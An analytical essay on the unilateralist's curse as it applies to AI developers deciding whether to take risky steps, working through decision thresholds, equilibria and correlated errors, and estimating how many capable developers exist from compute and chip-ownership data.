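# The unilateralist's curse when the number of capable AI developers is unknown

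## The unilateralist's curse and the number in its correction

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take a risky step too often when any one of them can take it alone. Each actor estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. Because the evidence is noisy, their estimates differ, and the actor with the most favourable estimate goes ahead whatever the others think. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) sets out the standard model of the effect and proposes a remedy.

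A developer of advanced AI can find itself in this position when it considers publishing the weights of a dangerous model, for example, or letting a system design its own successor. A developer, public or secret, is a capable actor if it could take the step in the period in question without anyone's permission. The actor count, N, is the number of capable actors, including the developer doing the reasoning. A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding a more favourable estimate before it acts, and the size of this correction depends on N. But some states run secret programmes, some companies do not announce their projects, and training keeps getting cheaper. There may therefore be hidden actors, whose existence or capability the developer does not know about, and in that case it does not know N.

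In one of Bostrom and colleagues' hypothetical cases, each of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet on its own by releasing sulfate aerosols. Each studies the matter separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) adds that the technique is cheap enough that most cities could probably afford it, and that with so many possible initiators somebody will almost certainly start, even if most of the world thinks it a terrible idea. Armstrong's version increases the number of actors without changing the merits of releasing the aerosols.

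Armstrong accepts the argument but asks where it matters in practice, since societies already have ways of catching individual misjudgments. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even when competing with many other laboratories, because later trials are meant to find the side effects. A single city is unlikely to re-engineer the climate over the world's objections, because states settle such things by long negotiation. Armstrong's exceptions are small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Future AI was the example that fit all three, though Armstrong expressly excluded the AI of 2016.

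### The model

Let V be the true value of the step for the common good, positive if the step is good on balance and negative if it is bad. No actor knows V. Each has its own signal, which in this model is an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent and come from a distribution F, where F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. A naive actor goes ahead whenever its estimate is above zero.

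Suppose V is negative. An actor rightly holds back as long as its error stays below −V, which has probability F(−V). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one of them wrongly acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and errors follow the standard normal distribution, F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor makes the mistake 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor makes it rises to about 50% with four actors, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so harmful that even the largest possible error could not make it look worthwhile.

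The same problem does not arise with good steps. If V = +1, four naive actors miss the opportunity only when all four underestimate it by more than 1, which happens less than once in a thousand times. Although the errors are symmetric, the group acts if one member says yes and holds back only if all N say no. It therefore acts too often even when every actor is unbiased, without the ordinary optimism that would push each actor's estimate upwards. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, on which the average judgment of a competent group gets closer to the truth as the group grows. Here the highest judgment decides, and it moves further above the truth as the group grows.

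Only some of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples clearly turned out badly. One that did began in 1859, when the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a couple of dozen rabbits to hunt. Many others could have done so and had not, and the rabbits went on to strip large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge other examples, such as the physicist Joseph Rotblat's decision to tell colleagues that an atomic bomb might be feasible. The model does not depend on how these cases turned out, because it describes how often a group acts over many such cases. It also applies, in a milder form, to steps that can be undone. It applies in reverse when any one party can veto a good project, because the most pessimistic party then decides.

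### The winner's curse and the decisive actor

Economists had found the same structure in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who tried in 1971 to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so poorly. Suppose a tract of seabed is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate its value without bias. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to be one that overestimated the tract's value, and it either loses money or earns less than it expected.

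The remedy in auctions is bid shading, or bidding below one's own estimate. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) illustrates the reasoning with several dealers bidding for a raw diamond that has the same resale value for all of them. If one dealer wins, the others must have valued the diamond less, which is evidence about its worth. A rational dealer therefore considers, before bidding, what the diamond would be worth *given that this bid wins*. The economist Robert Wilson worked out the best bids for such auctions in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that bidders should be more cautious when the value is more uncertain.

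A bidder also needs to be more cautious when there are more rivals, because beating fifty is stronger evidence of having overestimated than beating two. People seem to find this adjustment hard. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students and found that the winner's curse grew with the number of bidders. Each jar was worth $8. Thaler reports that the students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. He also reports experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin in which subjects bid higher in larger groups, although the theory required them to bid lower. Groups of three to five bidders made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction where theory predicted a gain of $4.68.

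The bidders had some excuse, because a larger field in an ordinary auction is a reason for caution but also a reason to bid more, since there are more rivals to beat. However, larger groups again lost money when the winner paid only the second-highest bid, a format that largely removes that reason to bid high. The model of Bostrom and colleagues removes it completely. The value of the step does not depend on who takes it, so an actor gains nothing by being the one to take it, and a larger number of actors is only a reason for caution.

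The counterpart of winning the auction is being decisive. An actor is decisive when no other actor takes the step, so that its own choice settles the outcome. If somebody else is going to take the step anyway, acting and holding back lead to the same result, so the actor can ignore that case. In the remaining case everyone else holds back, and the actor can infer that all the others looked at their own evidence and were not persuaded. It then has one refusal to weigh against its own favourable estimate if there are two actors, and nineteen if there are twenty. The actor can make this inference without observing the refusals or communicating with anyone, because it needs only to see that its decision matters in no other case.

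This reasoning turns into a threshold, the level an actor's own estimate must reach before it acts. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the working paper behind the 2016 article, define the best threshold as the T that maximises

∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV,

where P(V) describes how likely each value was before anyone looked at the evidence. The bracket is the probability that at least one of N actors has an estimate above T, so the integral is the average value the group obtains if every member uses T. The count enters as the exponent.

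If both V and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, the best threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. A lone actor with an estimate of 1 would expect a value of +0.5, after allowing for the tendency of extreme estimates to be exaggerated. So a member of a group of four should turn down some steps that look clearly worthwhile on its own evidence. When V = −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four actors wrongly goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. When V = +1, it raises the chance that all four hold back from almost nothing to about 6%.

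Bostrom and colleagues note that this method typically requires "knowing or estimating the number of other agents". The thresholds also assume that every actor knows how the values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. In a footnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors will have different starting beliefs, overlapping evidence and "uncertainty about the number of agents". They add that the model could include these factors but would become far more complex, and they do not attempt it.

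### The principle of conformity

The remedy Bostrom and colleagues proposed in 2016, the principle of conformity, is broader than the threshold. Under this principle, an actor motivated by the common good should lower its chance of acting alone to the point where, if everyone in its position did the same, the group would no longer be expected to act too often. (For vetoes, the actor should lower its chance of blocking alone.) The principle doesn't specify how to do this, but Bostrom and colleagues describe three methods, which differ in how much they depend on N.

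Collective deliberation, in which the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, requires no formula containing N. But the actors have to find one another, and one missing participant can make the deliberation fail. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the parties may be unable to identify each other, and the working paper adds that they may not even know of each other's existence. In their hydrogen bomb example, only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked in the late 1970s, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced it together and published it because they believed secrecy was feeding the Cold War. If the four governments had met and unanimously agreed to stay silent, they would still have left out the magazine. Sharing can also be dangerous when the disputed step is the release of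 information, and full discussion does not always bring agreement.

In what Bostrom and colleagues call the meta-rationality model, each actor adjusts its beliefs to allow for the others' judgments. They begin with Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same beliefs and their current opinions are common knowledge among them. Such people would not suffer from the curse, but they would have to know each other's opinions. The version that works without communication is the reasoning about decisiveness above, and this is the method that requires a value for N. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry it out, because humans are far from ideal reasoners and the value of a real project is seldom a single number.

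In moral deference, an actor keeps its own opinion but acts on the group's judgment. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". For instance, an actor might abide by an existing law or the result of a vote. Some of these rules require a list of the capable actors, while others work even if the number of actors is unknown.

Deference, whether in belief or only in action, means letting the actual or presumed judgment of other actors override one's own. The meta-rational actor presumes the judgment of every other capable actor, so it needs some idea of how many there are.

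### An example with a known count

The normal distributions make the threshold awkward to work with, but another footnote to the 2013 working paper contains a simpler case. Each actor sees a green light or a red light, and a green light is right 75% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues observe that actors who always go on green do worse than those who do so only some of the time, and that they should go on green less often as the number of actors rises. The case can be solved exactly once a few details are filled in.

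Suppose the step is equally likely to be good or bad. Each actor receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is correct with probability 3/4, independently of the others. The loss is 1 if a bad step is taken or a good one is missed. The actors decide simultaneously, without communicating. An actor holds back after an unfavourable signal and acts with probability s after a favourable one, where s = 1 for a naive actor.

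If the step is bad, each actor has a one-in-four chance of seeing a favourable signal. With five naive actors, the probability that at least one takes the bad step is therefore 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%. With ten, it is 94%.

A rational actor would not go along with this, even without hearing from anyone. The argument comes from jury theory. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote then matters only if all the other jurors vote guilty, which gives a strategic juror a reason to vote guilty against their own impression of the evidence. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* (2023), a post by Sami Petersen on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to the unilateralist's curse, where the step is avoided only if every actor declines to take it.

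Suppose all five actors follow their signals, and one of them receives a favourable signal. Its choice is decisive only if the other four hold back, which they do only when their signals are unfavourable. In that case there is one favourable signal and four unfavourable ones. Each favourable signal multiplies the odds that the step is good by three and each unfavourable one divides them by three, which leaves odds of 1 to 27, or a probability of about 4%. The actor should therefore hold back if everyone else follows their signals, so the rule is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single actor could gain by departing. Petersen's proof holds for three or more actors. With exactly two, the favourable and unfavourable signals cancel, and acting carries no expected loss.

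Always holding back is not an equilibrium either. If nobody ever acts, the others' inaction carries no information about their signals, so an actor with a favourable signal sees a 75% chance that the step is good and should act. The equilibrium must therefore lie in between, at the s for which a decisive actor with a favourable signal is indifferent between acting and holding back.

Finding it takes a few lines. The favourable signal gives odds of 3 to 1 that the step is good. Any other actor holds back with probability 1 − 0.75s if the step is good and 1 − 0.25s if it is bad, so the silence of all N − 1 others multiplies the odds by

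[(1 − 0.75s) / (1 − 0.25s)]^(N−1).

Indifference means that the odds end up even, so this factor must equal one third. Taking the (N − 1)th root gives (1 − 0.75s) / (1 − 0.25s) = r, where r = 3^(−1/(N−1)), and solving for s gives

s = (1 − r) / (0.75 − 0.25r).

For five actors, r is 0.76 and s is 0.43. For ten actors s is 0.22, and for twenty it is 0.11. In the post's example, fifteen actors each act on about 15% of favourable signals, which falls between the values for ten and twenty. Petersen's more general formula reduces to this one when the two mistakes are equally bad. The table compares the rule with naive behaviour. Because good and bad steps are equally likely, the expected loss is the average of the two error rates.

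| Actor count | Someone takes a bad step (naive) | Corrected s | Someone takes a bad step (corrected) | Everyone misses a good step (corrected) | Expected cost, naive | Expected cost, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 1.00 | 44% | 6% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.43 | 43% | 14% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.22 | 43% | 17% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.11 | 43% | 18% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

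The correction stops the risk from growing with the number of developers, but it does not come close to removing it. As N grows without limit, the chance of taking a bad step approaches 42% and the chance of missing a good one approaches 19%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern in juries: the unanimity rule can make both kinds of error common, and a larger jury may convict the innocent more often. The counterpart of a wrongful conviction is a good step that nobody takes, and in the table that error does rise with the number of developers. A single developer would have an expected loss of 0.25, so twenty perfectly rational developers who cannot talk to each other do slightly worse than one. Together they have far more evidence, but they cannot combine it. Petersen, whose post set out to show that rational actors largely escape the curse, grants that they are "still rather lousy"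 and would do much better by voting.

In this example, the number of capable actors, N, almost entirely determines s. The product of s and N is 2.1 for five actors and 2.2 for ten and for twenty. A developer can therefore approximate the right rule by dividing 2.2 by N, and if it believes N is twice as large, it should act about half as readily.

Randomising helps here because the actors share one outcome and cannot agree on which of them should act, so chance reduces the number who do. A reader of Petersen's post objected that someone who thinks a proposition 51% likely should bet on it every time, not 51% of the time, which is right for a lone bettor. The randomising is also needed partly because the signals are crude. If favourable evidence came in many grades of strength, each actor could act on only the strongest grades, as in the threshold model, without randomising. In that case, s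 would be the share of favourable signals that clear the threshold.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that, for any number of identical actors who share the same goals and cannot communicate, the best rule for all of them to follow together is always an equilibrium. It also proves that the equilibrium is weak when the rule involves chance, meaning that any single actor could change its own probabilities without altering the expected result. If the other four developers use s = 0.43, the expected cost is 0.29 whether the fifth acts on every favourable signal or on none. The gains in the table come from the whole pool using the rule, so a developer cannot secure them by its own caution if the others are naive.

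Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people reason in this way. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, put subjects in groups of three or six and found that, under a unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. Individuals behaved much as the theory predicts, though group decisions fitted it less well. Petersen also cites a study of federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. Thaler gives reasons to doubt that such skill carries over to new settings. Construction managers, who bid for contracts throughout their careers, did no better than students in a laboratory auction, and the experimenters suspected that they had learned rules of thumb for their own trade rather than the underlying principle. In another experiment, 69 business students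 tried to buy a company from a seller who knew its true worth, a problem in which every positive bid loses money on average. Each student had twenty attempts and saw the result after each one, but only five learned to bid a dollar or less. A developer deciding whether to take an irreversible step may get only one attempt.

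## Who belongs in the count

Bostrom and colleagues define the situation behind the unilateralist's curse as one in which each member of a group can take a step ["regardless of the cooperation or opposition of other members"]. An AI developer therefore belongs in the count of capable actors if it has everything the step requires, or could get it before the period ends, and if no outsider could stop the step by refusing permission.

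A company that could take the step counts as a capable actor whether or not it is willing to. If it holds back because it thinks the step would be a disaster, its restraint is evidence that the correction relies on. A licensing rule removes a company from the count only if being refused a license would stop it, so a company that could secretly break the rule still counts.

### One world, several counts

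*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI governance as a coordination failure and describes the number of independent actors as large and growing.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* includes laboratories, technology companies, universities, open-source communities and nations in its count, but warns that grouping them does not show that one model of payoffs fits them all. This count cannot be used to correct for the unilateralist's curse because it doesn't specify which action these actors could take. For example, most universities could not train a frontier model, but any university with a copy of one's weights could publish them.

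Who belongs in the count depends on the action. Training a model above some level of capability requires a large computing cluster. Using the model internally, for instance to design its successor, requires the weights and enough hardware to run them. Releasing the weights requires only a copy. Suppose three companies can train such a model, and two states that could not train it have stolen copies and can run them. The count is then three for training and five for either internal use or release.

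Who belongs in the count depends as much on the period considered as on the step. The staff of *The Progressive* did not know how the hydrogen bomb worked when they began, but they belonged in the count for any period long enough for them to work it out. Joseph Rotblat seems to have reasoned this way in 1939. Bostrom and colleagues report that he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments on uranium and could release the same information.

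To decide whom to count, a developer should choose the period over which it wants its restraint to make a difference. If it withholds model weights today and a dozen others will be able to publish similar ones by spring, a count of today's capable actors is too low. The model still applies when the actors decide months apart because, as *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out, decisions are simultaneous in game theory when the actors cannot see each other's choices.

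### Hard cases

A state that has stolen a model's weights belongs in the count of actors able to release the model, even though it may be years from training anything comparable. It also belongs in the count for internal use if it can run the model. If the company that developed the model has not noticed the theft, its count for release will be one too low, even if it has a perfect list of everyone able to train such a model.

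A firm that modifies an open-weight model cannot release the original, because somebody already has, but it may be able to take a new step, such as releasing a version with a dangerous ability that the original lacked. Legal definitions are a poor guide to when this happens. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the European Commission treats a firm that modifies a model as its provider if the change is significant, and presumes the change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's law instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

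Suppose a firm takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to modify it. The total crosses California's threshold, but the modification falls short of the European one-third. Neither test measures what the modified model can do. If a modification that uses little compute is enough to produce the dangerous ability, the firm is a capable actor whatever its legal status.

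A laboratory with a finished but unreleased model clearly belongs in the count, since it could release the model tomorrow. Outsiders can easily overlook it because they tend to judge a laboratory's capability by what it has published.

Two laboratories under one government's veto are harder to count. If neither can release a model without the government's approval, neither is a capable actor for release, and together with the government they count as one at most. In the example from the previous section, where signals are right 75% of the time, two naive laboratories acting freely would take a bad step 44% of the time. If the government must also receive its own favourable signal, this falls to 11%, below the 25% for a single free laboratory. But they would also miss a good step 30% of the time, up from 6%. The veto covers only what the government can see and stop. If it controls releases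 but not internal use, the laboratories still count as two for internal use.

If each nation can veto its own developers, the worldwide count is the number of governments that control a capable developer, plus any developers that no government controls. Bostrom and colleagues observe that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws creates a new unilateralist situation between nations, in which the nation most in favour of a step is the most likely to allow it.

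### Developers that declined to build

Some firms could have built the capability but chose not to because they judged the step to be bad. Such a firm counts as a capable actor only if it could still build the capability within the period. Excluding the rest creates a problem that Bostrom and colleagues raise about voting. A vote among capable actors favours enthusiasts, since it leaves out those who disapproved of the step and so never developed the capability.

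Leaving out the firms that declined can change the estimate greatly. Suppose ten firms receive signals like those in the previous section's example, and only the three with favourable signals go on to build. If those three pool their signals, the odds that the step is good seem to be 27 to 1, or 96%. But the other seven firms had unfavourable signals. With all ten signals included, the odds are 81 to 1 against, which puts the probability that the step is good at about 1%.

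The seven abstainers cannot take the step, so they don't add to the risk that somebody will, but their judgments belong among those a capable developer weighs. A developer therefore needs two lists, one of those who could act and one of those who have considered the matter. The second is probably harder to draw up, since firms rarely announce what they decided not to build or why. Many will have stayed out for lack of money, which is not evidence about the merits of the step. Those that stayed out on principle may also have known less, since a firm that never built the model has never tested it. Bostrom and colleagues point out in a note to their working paper that people who cannot take a step may lack information that bears on its value.

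Bostrom and colleagues thought one advantage of restricting a vote to capable actors was that they would often be relatively easy to identify. AI developers are much harder to identify if some of them are secret.

### Actors who defer and actors who will act regardless

Capable actors also differ in how they respond to the others. Suppose five of ten developers have bound themselves to hold back unless a joint vote approves the step. All ten could still act, but those five would hold back whatever their own evidence, so their inaction gives the others no information. The remaining five should therefore behave as a group of five, each acting on 43% of favourable signals instead of the 22% appropriate for a group of ten.

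A stubborn developer, which follows its own evidence and ignores everyone else, has the opposite effect. Its silence is highly informative because it holds back only after an unfavourable signal. Suppose one of five developers is known to be stubborn. If another developer has a favourable signal, the stubborn developer's silence cancels it and leaves the odds even. Any information in the silence of the other three would push the odds below even, so the four should hold back whatever their signals and leave the decision to the stubborn one. The expected loss is then 0.25, lower than the 0.29 that all five achieve by randomising. This works only if the four know about the stubborn developer and its evidence is as good as theirs.

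Some actors will take the step regardless of the evidence. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each start the same geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The fifth nation is still a capable actor, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be fair to exclude it from the vote because it will not make the same sacrifice as the others.

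Suppose there may be a hidden actor that is certain to act. Any other actor can then be decisive only if the hidden one does not exist. As long as its existence is unrelated to whether the step is good, the decisive case contains the same evidence as before, so the best rule for the others does not change. But the rule can achieve less, because in Armstrong's model the probability that nobody acts is the product of each actor's probability of holding back, and a single actor that is certain to act makes it zero.

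With five known developers, the corrected rule lowers the expected loss by 0.09 compared with naive behaviour. If there is an even chance of a hidden actor that is certain to act, the reduction halves to about 0.05. If that actor definitely exists, there is no reduction. These figures don't show whether a developer has a reason to act first.

### Correlated judgments

The discussion so far has treated each actor's error as independent of the others'. Real developers read the same papers and may run the same safety tests, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Armstrong's proof that the best common rule is an equilibrium allows for correlated observations, and in the threshold model the main effect of correlation is to make the group behave like a smaller one. A commenter on *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* was therefore too pessimistic in thinking that the analysis "goes out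 the window" when errors are correlated.

Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of actors has the same correlation c. Each actor's error can then be written as

√c · Y + √(1 − c) · U,

where Y is a shared part that is the same for everyone and U is a private part that is independent for each actor. Both follow the standard normal distribution. Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, use this decomposition to derive results for correlated errors from those for independent ones. The shared part moves every estimate equally and averages zero, so the expected highest error is the figure for N independent actors multiplied by √(1 − c).

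The expected highest error among ten independent actors is 1.54. At c = 0.5 it falls to 1.09, between the figures for four independent actors (1.03) and five (1.16). Other measures give similar results. If the true value of the step is −1, at least one of ten naive actors takes it 82% of the time when their errors are independent and 54% of the time at c = 0.5, compared with 50% for four independent actors and 58% for five. The best threshold for the ten also falls, from about 1.5 to about 1.1.

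The table shows how quickly the effective number shrinks for ten actors. The last column instead gives the number of independent estimates that would be as informative as the average of all ten.

| Correlation (c) | Expected highest error | Independent actors with a similar highest error | Independent estimates worth as much when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 6 to 7 | 3.1 |
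| 0.5 | 1.09 | 4 to 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 0.77 | 2 to 3 | 1.3 |

As developers' estimates become more dependent on one another, pooling them loses value faster than the curse weakens. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". At c = 0.5, developers who compared their estimates could do no better than two independent developers, however many took part. Ten such developers face the same risk from the curse as four or five independent ones, but pooling their estimates would provide less evidence than two independent developers could.

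Correlation also affects how much a hidden actor adds to the risk. With the ten naive developers at c = 0.5, the chance that one of them takes the bad step is 54%. An eleventh developer of the same kind raises this to 56%. If the eleventh is instead a secret state programme whose errors are independent of theirs, the chance rises to 61%. The isolation that makes a programme hard to find may also make its judgment more independent.

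Adding actors does not remove the error they share. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors does not correct the mistake. They prove that as a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. People can share an error without talking to each other. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, cites economic advisers in 2007, who shared theoretical assumptions and had all seen the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

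In the threshold model at c = 0.5, the shared part adds 1 or more to every developer's estimate about 8% of the time. When it adds exactly 1, a step worth −1 looks neutral on average, and at least one of ten naive developers is almost certain to take it. Even if all ten use the best threshold of about 1.1, the chance that at least one goes ahead is nearly even, compared with less than 2% when the shared part is zero. A higher count would not help them find the mistake, because one developer working alone would have made it too. They would need different evidence, such as a test that none of them has run.

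To set its threshold, a developer has to estimate how many actors can take the step, how independently they judge it, and how many of them would defer. Suppose it believes that fourteen developers, including itself, could release a certain kind of model. Four have agreed to abide by a joint decision, and the errors of the other ten have a correlation of about 0.5. It should then be about as cautious as a member of a group of four or five independent actors. Known developers' past decisions and public commitments offer some evidence for these estimates. Hidden actors leave no such record, so a developer has to guess their number, their independence, and their willingness to defer.

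## How uncertain the number of capable developers is

A developer can estimate N by counting the developers it knows of, then allowing for what they have not disclosed and for programmes nobody has announced. Most of the public evidence concerns computing power, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count than projects.

### Visible developers

The research institute Epoch AI lists publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that pose systemic risks. The list runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from twelve developers. Seven of the twelve are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) and three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu). The other two are Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi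 Arabia.

The number depends heavily on the compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. The mid-2025 list has only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. There is also no agreement on which level is dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

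The estimates are also rough. Many developers don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch AI often infers it from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 more models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

The list is now well over a year old. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. One company can train several models, and the twelve developers on the list averaged 2.75 each. At that ratio, 30 models would mean about eleven developers, with about four in the conservative scenario and 29 in the aggressive one.

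The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments dated 29 September 2026, make up a shorter list. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six are on Epoch AI's list, but the other six developers on that list, including all three Chinese ones, did not sign. One of the Chinese developers is Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A developer that counted only the signatories would miss Z.ai, even though anyone can download its model.

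Researchers had tried to count the field before large language models dominated it. In 2017 Seth Baum published *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. He found 45 projects in 30 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 in 37 countries. They also re-examined 2017 and concluded that 70 projects had been active that year, so the first survey had missed at least 25, more than a third of the total. The second survey searched more databases and took suggestions from readers of the first, so the missing projects need not have been secret.

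Both surveys used only published information and gave their totals as lower bounds. Fitzgerald and colleagues identified nine projects with military connections, mostly in basic research, and no major strategic military project. They took the absence of large government projects to suggest that no government was then aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. That absence is weak evidence about secret programmes, which don't appear in published sources.

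For most purposes the surveys' totals are also too high. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest, so few of the 72 projects could have taken a step that required an advanced model. Fitzgerald and colleagues also had to exclude many organisations that claimed to be working on AGI but showed no other sign of it.

### What known developers have not disclosed

Even a complete list of developers would not show what each can do today. Epoch AI notes that its data cover only publicly known models and that publication comes some time after training.

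In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave it to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. How long such restraint matters depends on how quickly others catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by October or November. A rival with a closed model might have matched it sooner, and had no obligation to announce it.

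Undisclosed work at known companies adds a limited amount of uncertainty, because the number of those companies is known. Suppose a developer knows of twelve companies, including itself, that might have a particular capability, and four of them have demonstrated it. Undisclosed work at the other eight can bring the number of capable developers to at most twelve.

Computing power offers a rough check on which of the eight could have caught up, but outsiders have to estimate that too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval is this wide even though OpenAI publishes the electrical capacity of its data centres.

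Anthropic's figure is less certain because it depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how its investors see Anthropic. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests several ways to reconcile the two figures, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one.

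These figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The White House Accord could reduce this uncertainty a little. As Mascellino describes it, each signatory should have an outside auditor check the controls on its models, including during training, so the auditors may learn about capabilities that rivals cannot see. But they report to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements.

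### Secret programmes and missing chips

The public evidence on secret state programmes is indirect. Prosecutors and journalists have documented large diversions of export-controlled chips, and researchers cannot identify the owners of many other chips. The claim that some state secretly trains advanced models on such chips is only a suspicion.

Chip accounting at least limits how large such a programme could be. Only a few companies can make the necessary parts: TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Researchers can therefore estimate how many AI chips exist and who bought them. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. (They call these chips, but the total is close to Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.)

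Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Smuggling makes the bound less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the source of the ownership data, excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that range exceeds the million chips in the bound, which is possible because a smuggled chip may still appear in the accounts under the name of the company that first bought it. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, a Singaporean cloud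 company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

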